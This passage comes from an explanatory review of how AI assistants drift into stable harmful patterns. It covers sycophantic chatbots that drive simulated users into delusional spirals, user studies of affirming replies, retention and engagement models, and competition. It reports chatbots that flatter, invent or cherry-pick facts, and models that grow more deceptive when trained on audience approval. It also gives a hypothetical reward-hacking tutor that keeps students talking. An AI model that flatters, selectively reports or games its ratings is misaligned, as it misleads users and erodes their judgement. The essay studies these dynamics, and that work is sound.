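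The proof's condition is far stricter than simple cases require. In the two-style example, with reference data split evenly between A and B, a direct calculation shows that the even split is the only equilibrium when users' picks make up less than two thirds of the data. Above two thirds, there are again two tilted equilibria. When picks make up 90% of the data, the favoured style settles at about 92%.

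The image experiments support the same conclusion. With 10% picks and 90% reference images, the generator stayed close to an even mix of classes whichever class the simulated users preferred at first. The theorem does not cover these experiments, because they used τ = 5, for which it requires η to be below about one in ten billion. The results are therefore evidence that a much weaker condition is enough.

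A single equilibrium may not be a good one, because it depends on the reference data. If the reference answers flatter people, the model will too. Wei and colleagues compute the cheapest reference data that keep chosen features above a minimum. In one test, the target was for each of four rare image classes to make up at least 8% of the output. All four classes missed the target when an even mix of reference images made up half the training data. A mix designed for the purpose met it while making up only a third of the training data, but cost slightly more because the rare images were more expensive. For an assistant, someone would first have to decide which features to protect, and then find outside answers whose writers had not already picked up the assistant's habits.

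### How a careful reasoner can be misled

Preferences may drift through exposure alone. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether even a person who weighs evidence properly can be led into false beliefs, using a simulated user who follows Bayes' rule exactly. In delusional spiralling, as the paper defines it, people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. The paper cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project.

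The simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts at 50%. In truth they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger.
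3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks it at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief.

At first, the user assumes that every reply is impartial. A fact that points to danger is then 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (0.6 against 0.4), so

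new odds of danger = old odds × 1.5 after a fact pointing to danger, or old odds / 1.5 after a fact pointing to safety

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as a user reaching 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds. Reaching that confidence takes 12 more reports of danger than of safety. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of reaching it is below 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends. The team ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates (the share of replies that are sycophantic). Spirals became more common as the rate rose. At 100%, when the chatbot invented all its evidence to suit what users said, half of them spiraled.

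False claims alone do not explain this. Another simulated chatbot made false claims at random and caused fewer spirals at every rate above zero. Because its errors did not depend on what the user believed, holding a mistaken belief did not lead the user to receive more support for it.

The team then restricted the chatbot to true facts. Spirals became less common but did not disappear, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous and every reply is sycophantic. In this set-up, the chatbot can support her unless both facts point to safety, so she hears of a danger 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. Everything she hears is true, but she mistakes the chatbot's selection for a random sample.

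When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears of a danger only if both facts point that way, which happens 16% of the time. If q is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, then overall

chance that the next fact points to danger = 0.16 + 0.48 × q

At q = 50%, the chance that a fact points to danger is 40%, and she tends to move towards the truth. Above about 71%, facts that point to danger outnumber the others, and she tends to move further from the truth. Bad luck early on can carry her past this threshold. False certainty is then stable, because a user who begins to doubt usually soon hears something that restores her confidence.

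This depends on how often the chatbot is sycophantic. The same calculation shows that a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood keeps hearing mostly supporting facts only if more than 42% of replies are sycophantic. Below that rate, she would recover on average if she kept talking. Chandra and colleagues found significantly more spirals even at a rate of 10%, but they counted everyone who ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood, including people who would later have changed their minds. Their count doesn't measure stability, but it is a reasonable measure of danger, because such a person may cancel a vaccination in the meantime. As an order-of-magnitude estimate for real models, they cite a 2025 study that found sycophancy rates of 50–70%.

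### Why a warning only partly helps

In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how it would choose its replies, but not how often it does so. She has to estimate both the sycophancy rate and the truth about vaccines from the same conversation. This knowledge made spirals much rarer at every sycophancy rate. If the chatbot could invent facts, spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 10% to 50%, but declined at higher rates because constant agreement revealed the sycophancy. If it could report only true facts, they remained more common at every rate from 20% upwards. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that could invent facts. The team suggests this is probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

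When the chatbot supports a user's opinion about vaccines, it may be flattering her or she may be right. If she becomes more confident that she is right, the agreement looks less like flattery, and she gives the next reply more weight. An unlucky run of facts can therefore mislead her both about vaccines and about whether the chatbot is flattering her.

Bayes' rule limits how often this can happen to a warned user. To move from 50% to 99% confidence in a falsehood, she needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is false. Such misleading evidence turns up in at most one in 99 conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. One in 99 would still be a large number of people for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The limit doesn't protect an unwarned user, because she is wrong about how the chatbot works. Most of the danger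 in the model comes from that mistake, and the "ideal" in the paper's title describes how she reasons from it.

Real people may benefit less from a warning. Chandra and colleagues point to newspaper reports of two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral anyway. They also cite several user studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

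The results also depend on the user's starting belief. In the reported cases, people came to believe that they were trapped in a false universe or had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and few would have given such ideas a 50% chance at first. A user who starts at 1% needs 23 more supporting reports than opposing ones to reach 99%, while a user who starts at 50% needs 12. Chandra and colleagues note that a more accurate starting belief makes spirals rarer overall but does not change which chatbots cause more of them.

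How the user talks matters too. If she asked neutral questions, the chatbot would have no opinion to agree with and the loop would break. If she always voiced the view she considered more likely, instead of sometimes voicing the other, the ridge would move from 71% to 50%.

The assumption that matters most is that the user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. Suppose she is nearly certain of the falsehood and every reply is a true but selected fact. She would then need about 1.4 impartial facts from elsewhere per reply to start recovering. If 60% of replies are sycophantic, roughly one outside fact for every two replies is enough. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which beliefs have two stable states, one of them delusional. Outside information can move a user out of the delusional state if it is strong and authentic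 enough to overcome the feedback. But people in a spiral often withdraw from their friends and families, and so lose the sources that could correct them. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this withdrawal but leave it out of their model.

### What one conversation changes

Experiments with people can test the first step of the process, whether agreement from a chatbot makes a person more certain. The study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, included three experiments with 2,405 participants. Its live-chat experiment provided the early evidence that people rate an affirming chatbot more highly. The study also measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do.

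The abstract states that the models did so "49% more often than humans", and reports have repeated the phrase, including The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On general requests for advice, the human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so read literally, the phrase would put the models at about 58%. But the study's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, and these differences run from 38 to 55 percentage points, according to the caption in The Decoder. An average increase of 49% over the baseline would be only 19 points, less than the lowest model's. The figure must therefore be in percentage points. The models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. (The paper gives the average as 48 in one place and 49 in another, and the preprint by Cheng and colleagues gave 47 and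 50.)

These rates count only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model meant replies to just 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The models also endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, even though the forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong.

In the three experiments, people received replies that either affirmed or criticised the user's behaviour in a conflict. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table gives the difference in ratings between those who received affirming replies and those who received critical ones.

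| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had a settled view of the conflict. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, which is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody sent them. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming replies.

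People still preferred the affirming replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the first imagined conflict, they were also 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. They had more trust in the affirming model's competence and integrity. Many called it objective, fair or honest, and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. Chandra and colleagues' model includes a user who mistakes a flatterer for an impartial source, and these results make such a user plausible.

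Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label reduced the effect on people's judgement. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The label disclosed only that the reply came from an AI, not that it might be flattering, so this doesn't settle whether warnings work.

The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral condition, because the team found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from flattery making people more certain, criticism making them less certain, or both. All participants lived in the United States, and the conflicts in the live chat were fairly minor.

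This effect of a single conversation could become an equilibrium only if the added certainty lasted, people returned to the flattering assistant as they said they would, and their ratings shaped its successor. Cheng and colleagues name these as ways the harm might compound and leave them to future research.

### Three weeks of use

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks, long enough to test whether effects build up. Users grew less satisfied with their real-world social interactions over that time. Support from other people usually does more than make someone feel better in the moment. It can also bring them closer to others and make them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Sycophantic AI consistently made participants feel good during the conversations, but the team found no increase in intellectual humility or in connection to real-world relationships, which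 it describes as missing benefits.

These null results count against the hope that feeling supported by a chatbot improves the rest of a person's life, at least within a few weeks, though they don't show that people became less humble or more isolated. A satisfaction score could be misleading here, because it would have measured only how pleasant the conversations were.

The fall in satisfaction with other people is the more worrying result because it could help make a harmful pattern stable. Friends and relatives are the most likely source of facts that could correct a mistaken belief, and a person who finds their company less rewarding may turn to the assistant more. However, the trial tested only the users' half of the feedback loop, because the chatbot did not learn from their reactions. To show that users had reached a stable state, researchers would have to follow them until the changes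 levelled off, then give them a less flattering assistant for a while and see whether they went back to their old habits.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows what users approve of outside an experiment. It analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used another Claude model to look for three kinds of risk: that the user would come to believe something false, hand moral judgements over to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions and write personal messages.

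Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The team calculates that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases in that time. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

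Conversations with a risk of false beliefs often looked like the spirals in the simulations. The assistant mostly validated what users already suspected, for example by treating a technical glitch as proof of surveillance, and seldom invented facts. Users then built on the validation, and in most groups of conversations the team examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The risk more often stayed level when users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions.

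Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. In every subject area, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. In a smaller number of conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. Among these, ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral judgement against their own values, often because the users had come back to express regret. One user who had sent a message drafted by the assistant complained that "it wasn't me".

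Developers can therefore use approval ratings to detect harm that users recognise before they rate a response, but a user who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it. Training on these ratings would correct some of the bad advice but reward responses that support the delusions.

The comparison has a weakness that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues avoid. It doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply, and people who come for validation may give high ratings whatever the reply. Users also rated whole conversations, so they may have liked other parts of them. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, as judged by a model from a single transcript, because the researchers could not see what users did afterwards.

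High ratings from users also do not necessarily carry over into the reward that trains a model. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from a growing number of them. The share of risky answers among its picks changed little. On these prompts, the preference model therefore had little or no bias towards risky answers, but it also did not protect users from them.

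Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the highest-risk subject areas, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain it. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 but continued over several months. Possible causes include a loop between users and models, users becoming more comfortable confiding in an assistant, and better models making fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, which would raise the share of personal conversations among those rated. The study cannot separate these explanations because it did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

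## When it pays to keep users just satisfied

A provider can also keep a pattern in place because it earns more that way. In an invented example, a provider ends up giving people just enough help to stop them leaving, even though it could give them more at no extra cost.

### A provider at the retention threshold

Let an assistant's quality be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well it solves a user's problems. The user's outside option, the best alternative she could switch to, is worth 0.7 on the same scale. Switching would cost her 0.2, because she would have to learn a new product and give up the notes that the old one has stored about her. She stays as long as

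quality + switching cost ≥ outside option

Her retention threshold, the level of satisfaction below which she leaves, is therefore 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The provider earns 1 per session, and a better assistant solves a problem in fewer sessions. Suppose the average number of sessions per problem is 2 minus the assistant's quality, and the provider already has a version with a quality of 0.9 that costs no more to run.

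| Quality | Does the user stay? | Provider's earnings per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | 0 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 1.1 |

The provider earns most when quality is 0.5. If an update raises quality to 0.6, earnings fall by 0.1 per problem, and a provider that releases whichever version earns more will return to 0.5. If an update lowers quality to 0.4, users leave and the provider earns nothing more from them. Quality can settle at 0.5 without anyone planning it, as long as the provider compares versions by their earnings in tests long enough for unhappy users to leave.

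A drop in quality disrupts the pattern more easily than a rise does. A company that tries the worse version on a few users can withdraw it before the others notice. If it releases that version to everyone and users leave, restoring quality to 0.5 will not bring them back. They now have the alternative, worth 0.7, and if the effort of returning also offsets 0.2 of quality, they will come back only for a quality of 0.9.

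At 0.5 the user is indifferent between staying and leaving, because leaving would also give her 0.5, the alternative's 0.7 minus the switching cost of 0.2. She gets 0.2 less than someone who chose the alternative from the start, and 0.4 less than she would get from the version the provider is holding back. If a rival improves and her outside option rises to 0.9, the provider has to raise quality to 0.7 to keep her. Removing the switching cost would also force it to raise quality to 0.7.

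Flattery weakens this protection. Suppose it adds 0.2 to how satisfied the user feels without solving any of her problems. The provider can then cut quality to 0.3 and she will stay, because the service still feels like 0.5 to her. She would be better off leaving, which would really give her 0.5, but she doesn't notice. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to an affirming chatbot, so flattery plausibly works this way, though the figure of 0.2 is invented. If a rival also flatters, making the alternative feel like 0.9, the provider can respond by increasing its own flattery instead of helping her more.

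The result depends on how the provider makes money. If users pay a flat monthly fee and the provider pays for the computing power used in each session, a problem that takes longer to solve lowers profit, so the provider would rather offer the version with a quality of 0.9.

New customers can also change the result. They have no switching cost, so they compare the assistant directly with the alternative and join only if its quality is at least 0.7. At that quality the provider earns 1.3 per problem. If each user brings one problem, 16 newcomers for every 100 existing users are enough to make 0.7 more profitable than 0.5. A provider therefore has a reason to improve while its market is growing, but less reason once most potential customers have chosen an assistant.

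Users also differ in how good their alternatives are. If outside options range evenly from 0.4 to 1.0, with the same average of 0.7, the provider earns most at a quality of 0.8, which is just enough to keep the users with the best alternatives. Everyone else benefits because those users would leave if quality fell. But if the provider can tell users apart and adjust quality for each one, it could give each user just enough quality to stay, and those with the worst alternatives would get only 0.2. Similarly, the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users misled people selectively, based on stored notes.

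### Users who stay longer than they want to

A provider that wants only to please its users can produce much the same result. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan analyse a platform that tries to make people as well off as possible but sees only how long they stay. Each user has a considered side, which knows what it wants from a visit, and an impulsive side, which reacts to the latest item. After each item, the impulsive side moves straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to continue. The paper calls p the content's moreishness, as with crisps that make people want another.

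Let L be the average number of items that the considered side wants, v the average value of each of these, and 1 the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes. Once she has had enough, the impulsive side still takes M = p / (1 − p) further items on average, which bring her nothing. Then

session length = L + M

net benefit of a visit = L × (v − 1) − M

The considered side knows about the impulsive one, and stays away altogether if it expects a visit to do more harm than good. With L = 4 and v = 1.5, greater moreishness has these effects:

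| Moreishness p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 items | 2 |
| 1/2 | 5 items | 1 |
| 2/3 | 6 items | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 items (she stays away) | 0 |

As a platform makes its content more moreish, a user's sessions get longer, which looks like success, until she suddenly quits. Her sessions are longest just before that point, when she gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. A platform that maximises session length therefore keeps the user exactly at her retention threshold, even though it doesn't intend to exploit her.

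Moreish content can also be better. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + p. As p rises to ½, sessions get longer and the net benefit rises from 2 to 3. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls. It reaches zero at p = 0.84, where sessions last more than nine items. A platform that measures only session length can't tell when it has passed the best point.

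The most engaging content can also differ from the content that is best for users because it gives them less per item while keeping their interest for longer. For example, a long series of instructional videos might replace one short video that would have been enough. This can happen without any impulsive behaviour, and it resembles the assistant that takes more sessions to solve a problem. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result they could have.

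These theorems describe people who scroll through a feed, and the paper contains no data on real users. In the model, users know how much they gain from an average visit and don't form habits. Unlike a feed, a chatbot waits for its user to type something, which gives her considered side a chance to step in. In one extension of the model, the user chooses the next item from a list, which is closer to a chatbot that suggests several follow-up questions. A longer list gives her better options, but it also makes it more likely that one of them tempts her impulsive side. The list that maximises engagement therefore tends to be longer than the list that is best for her, though not always, because a longer list can also make her choosier.

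### What it takes to steer the system

A user who recognises this problem could try to teach the system what she really wants. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how patient she would have to be. In the model, the system offers one of two kinds of item. The tempting kind holds every user's attention for longer, but some users benefit more from the other kind. The user decides deliberately whether to accept an item, but impulse determines how long she spends on it. The system aims to maximise engagement and learns from each choice what sort of user she is.

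She can show her preference by refusing tempting items, but then she loses the smaller reward that they would have given her. When most other users' behaviour favours the tempting items, refusing pays only if

horizon > better reward / (better reward − tempting reward)

where the horizon is roughly the number of interactions ahead that she takes into account. If the better item is worth 1 to her and the tempting one 0.5, she has to look more than two interactions ahead. If the tempting item is worth 0.95, she has to look more than 20 ahead. Steering is therefore hardest when each tempting item is only slightly worse than the alternative, and a small loss can go on for a very long time. A less patient user accepts every tempting item, so the system keeps offering them. If enough users share her tastes and are ready to refuse, the system offers the better items from the start.

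A button that lets users show their dislike can make steering easier, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the tempting item is worth 0.8 and holds a user's attention twice as long as the better one, and clicking reduces her payoff by 0.1. The horizon she needs to steer the system falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because the system can learn what she wants from the click and she no longer has to refuse every tempting item.

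Shirali gives two hypothetical examples of how this could apply to chatbots. A therapy chatbot might prolong conversations with validating replies that delay a patient's progress, and a chatbot that charges per call might earn more when an engineer's quick question takes longer. The theory assumes that the user knows what each item is worth to her and that the system interprets her choices correctly. A user who mistakes flattery for good advice, for example, would not know to refuse it.

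### When dissatisfied users disappear from the data

Users who can't steer an assistant can still leave it. In the threshold model, the prospect of losing them forces the provider to keep quality up. But a company that retrains on its current users also loses the data of everyone who leaves. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) model this process in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In each round, users are more likely to leave if the model serves them badly, some new users join, and the company retrains to minimise the average error over its current users.

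One of their examples has two groups who want opposite things. For an assistant, these could be people who want blunt answers (−1) and people who want flattering ones (+1). The company sets the assistant's tone to the average of what its current users want. A user stays for another round with probability exp(−d²), where d is the distance between this tone and the one she wants. Equal numbers of newcomers join from each group.

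With equal groups, the tone is 0 and 37% of each group stays, but this fixed point is unstable. If flattery-seekers are slightly more numerous, the tone moves towards them, so more of them stay and more of the others leave. A small imbalance grows by about 10% per round, until the tone fits one group almost perfectly and only 2% of the other group's members stay for another round. Chance determines which group the tone ends up fitting.

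The company would see its figures improve throughout. The average squared distance between the tone and what current users want falls from 1 to nearly 0, because the users the tone suits worst have left and are no longer counted. If those who leave are the ones who want blunt answers, almost all the remaining feedback will favour flattery.

Departures don't always have this effect. If users were twice as sensitive, so that each stayed with probability exp(−2d²), only 14% would remain after a round at the balanced tone. Most users would then be newcomers, and because newcomers arrive in equal numbers, a small imbalance would shrink by about a third per round. People who leave may also find a rival product that suits them better, in which case the split between the two products doesn't harm them.

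Hashimoto and colleagues propose training that gives extra weight to the users whom the model serves worst, without needing to know which group anyone belongs to. In a simulation with two groups, ordinary retraining usually began to fail one of them after about 300 rounds, while the alternative kept its accuracy at about 80%. The team also asked people to copy tweets using an autocomplete system. For tweets in African-American English, median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 with the alternative training and 3.7 with ordinary training, and 85% rather than 70% answered yes when asked whether they would keep using the system. The team simulated the changes over time because a live experiment would have cost too much.

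This remedy protects dissatisfied users by giving their ratings extra weight, regardless of why they are dissatisfied. If the unhappiest users want an assistant to endorse their delusions, the extra weight would make the assistant more sycophantic.

### When rivals compete for approval

When a rival improves, users have a better alternative, which should force the provider to improve too. But competition can also break up a bad pattern without establishing a better one, because services that keep retraining may never settle down. Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, analyse people who choose between services such as digital lenders, each of which learns only from its own users. If the services retrain only on their latest customers, they can swing back and forth indefinitely. If they also use data from earlier customers, under certain conditions they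 converge to a state in which every service classifies all its customers correctly.

Competition also rewards whatever wins people over, even if it doesn't help them more. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small public models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. They then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. Another language model checked the texts for false or harmful content.

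The table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the share of texts that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate | Deceptive texts before training | Deceptive texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
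| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts also increased in both models. In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

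The increases sound larger in the paper's abstract because it gives them relative to low starting rates. The "188.6%" rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains and harms from different experiments. The 6.3% rise in sales comes from Llama trained with the first method, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with the other. With the first method, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. El and Zou also didn't measure actual sales. The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons.

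Part of the result also held for real people. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). There was no such test for elections or social media. It is also unclear how much the deception helped the models win. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly more persuasive, and Llama's social media posts became less deceptive even as they grew more persuasive.

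The study is weaker evidence about rivalry than its title suggests. During training, the competing texts came from the same model, so a company without rivals could apply the same pressure by picking its model's most persuasive draft. El and Zou did not let rival models adapt to each other over many rounds, which would be needed to find out whether they settle into a deceptive equilibrium. The results do show that a model can become more deceptive when it is trained on an audience's preferences, and companies that compete for customers have a strong incentive to train models this way.

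### When nobody wants to leave alone

In the threshold model, a user's outside option does not depend on what other people do. For some products it does, because people who don't use them miss out on what everyone else is doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this in experiments where college students made choices about TikTok and Instagram with real incentives. Both platforms made the students better off by the standard measure of a product's benefit to its users, which takes other people's use as given, but worse off once the team included the harm that a platform does to people who aren't on it. An earlier version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

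Invented numbers show how both results can be true. Suppose a student's wellbeing is 0 if nobody uses a platform, −5 if everyone uses it, and −15 if everyone but her uses it. She would pay up to 10 to keep her account, so the platform appears to benefit her, but she would also pay up to 5 for it to disappear. The pattern is stable because no student gains by leaving on her own, even though all would gain by leaving together. A rival's better product might not help, because its first users would still be cut off from their friends.

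The experiments did not cover chatbots. Most conversations with an assistant are private, so a person who gives it up doesn't lose touch with friends in the same way. The trap is more plausible at work or in school, where someone who stops using an assistant may fall behind colleagues or classmates who continue.

### Are chatbot users near the threshold?

Disclosures by OpenAI and Meta show that companies select models partly for return visits or engagement, which could move a product towards the retention threshold. They don't show that either company gave users less help than it could have, or that users were close to leaving. Few users seem to have left during the week-long test of the failed version 12 of Meta's characters. This is a small hint that users were not close to leaving, because a worse version should drive away many users who are at their threshold, but the test may have been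 too short to show such departures.

A change in users' alternatives would be more informative. If a provider has been holding back help, it should improve its assistant soon after a rival does, or after it becomes easier for users to take their stored notes elsewhere. A provider that was already offering its best version could not respond so quickly. To rule out coincidence, a researcher would have to show that the provider had the better version before the change, and usually only the company has that evidence.

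## How these equilibria differ from goal misspecification

The provider in the threshold model maximises earnings, while its users want their problems solved. This is a case of goal misspecification, and so are many of the other patterns described so far. That raises the question of whether a degraded stable equilibrium is just a misspecified goal under another name. Three related terms often come up in the same discussions, and a chatbot that tutors students in algebra can illustrate all four:

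- Goal misspecification, as before, is a mismatch between the training objective and what designers or users want. The developer wants students to learn but trains the tutor on their ratings, and students rate a finished answer above a patient explanation.
- Reward hacking means that a system earns a high score through a loophole in how the score works. The rating form appears only when a session ends normally, so the tutor keeps dissatisfied students talking until they close the window.
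- Goal misgeneralisation means that a system learns the wrong goal from a correct objective, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in training. The developer rewards real learning, and every student in training learns best by working problems out, so the tutor never reveals an answer, even to a teacher who needs an answer key.
- Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its connection with what it stands for once someone optimises it. Ratings used to rise with students' progress, but after the developer has selected several versions for high ratings, they no longer show who is learning.

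All four concern a gap between what someone wants and what a system measures or learns, but none implies that the tutor would return to its bad habit after a disturbance.

### A repair test

To find out what keeps a pattern in place, a developer can correct the objective, leave everything else as it is, including the current model, the company's data collection methods and the habits users have formed, and then continue training. If the pattern disappears, the wrong objective was sustaining it; otherwise, something else is.

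With a fixed reward model and users who don't change, the pattern usually disappears once the developer corrects the reward. In the earlier example, a reward that favoured agreement raised endorsement of a false belief from 20% to 83% at β = 3. If the developer changes the reward so that endorsing the belief and correcting it earn the same, the ideal policy goes back to 20%. But if the developer has meanwhile made the flattering model the new reference for the penalty, the same change leaves endorsement at 83%, because the penalty now keeps the policy close to that model.

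### When the reward favours flattery

Whether a reward tilt counts as misspecification depends on what the reward is for. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward is meant to check correctness, as a proof checker does, a bias towards wrong answers is a specification failure. But a reward model trained on preferences is meant to reflect what raters like, so its tilt reflects statistical patterns in their choices. A developer who wants accurate answers and trains on such a model has still misspecified the goal, even if the model predicts raters perfectly.

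Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when an objective omits something that people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They prove that if optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. They also identify conditions under which this must push the person's well-being below any given level. Loosely, this happens if sufficiently extreme states of the world are all either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

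Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and wellbeing at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. The objective covers only revenue and engagement quality. As the system shifts resources towards them, the total first rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5, and then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement quality at 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

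That end state is stable as long as the objective stays the same, because any disturbance lowers the score and further optimisation restores it. It would not survive the repair test, because with all four attributes in the objective, the same optimiser would return each to 5.

A retraining loop can make the pattern outlast the objective that produced it. Suppose a company trains each new model on its predecessor's answers and samples them at a low temperature, a setting that makes common answers even more common. Let the odds of flattery be the share of flattering answers divided by the share of candid ones. In this invented example, the sampling squares the odds and the reward then multiplies them by w:

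next odds of flattery = w × (current odds)²

The original reward favours flattery (w = 2), while the corrected reward favours candour (w = ½). The table shows the share of flattering answers.

| Round | Reward never corrected | Corrected after round 2 | Corrected after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 83% | 56% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 44% | 93% |
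| 5 | almost 100% | 23% | 99% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 4% | almost 100% |

Correcting the reward after round 2 works, but waiting until after round 3 is too late. Under the corrected reward, the threshold between the two basins of attraction is a share of 67%. The misspecified reward pushed the assistant past that threshold in round 3, and the loop has since been strong enough to keep it there even without that reward. To bring the assistant back, the company would need a reward that cuts the odds to less than a fifth of their previous value each round. It could also stop sampling at a low temperature, and the corrected reward would then halve the odds each round.

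Meta's emoji experiment came close to testing a repair on a real model. The team hid emojis from the reward model, but emoji use kept rising. The correction was mild because it only removed a reward for emojis, without penalising them.

### When the objective is right

In an earlier example, a greedy learner stopped asking a clarifying question after one unlucky trial, even though asking pleases 80% of users and answering immediately pleases only 60%. Suppose that users' approval measures exactly how much the assistant helps them. The objective is then already correct, so the repair test leaves it unchanged and the pattern stays. A result by Banihashem and colleagues shows that this can also happen in a richer model of retraining where the AI and its users share the same goal.

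The assistant has too little data on asking a question first. After one failure, two successful trials would raise the average for asking to 67%, above the roughly 60% for answering immediately. If the company ordered two more trials, there would be a 64% chance that both succeeded, in which case the assistant would switch to asking without any change to its objective.

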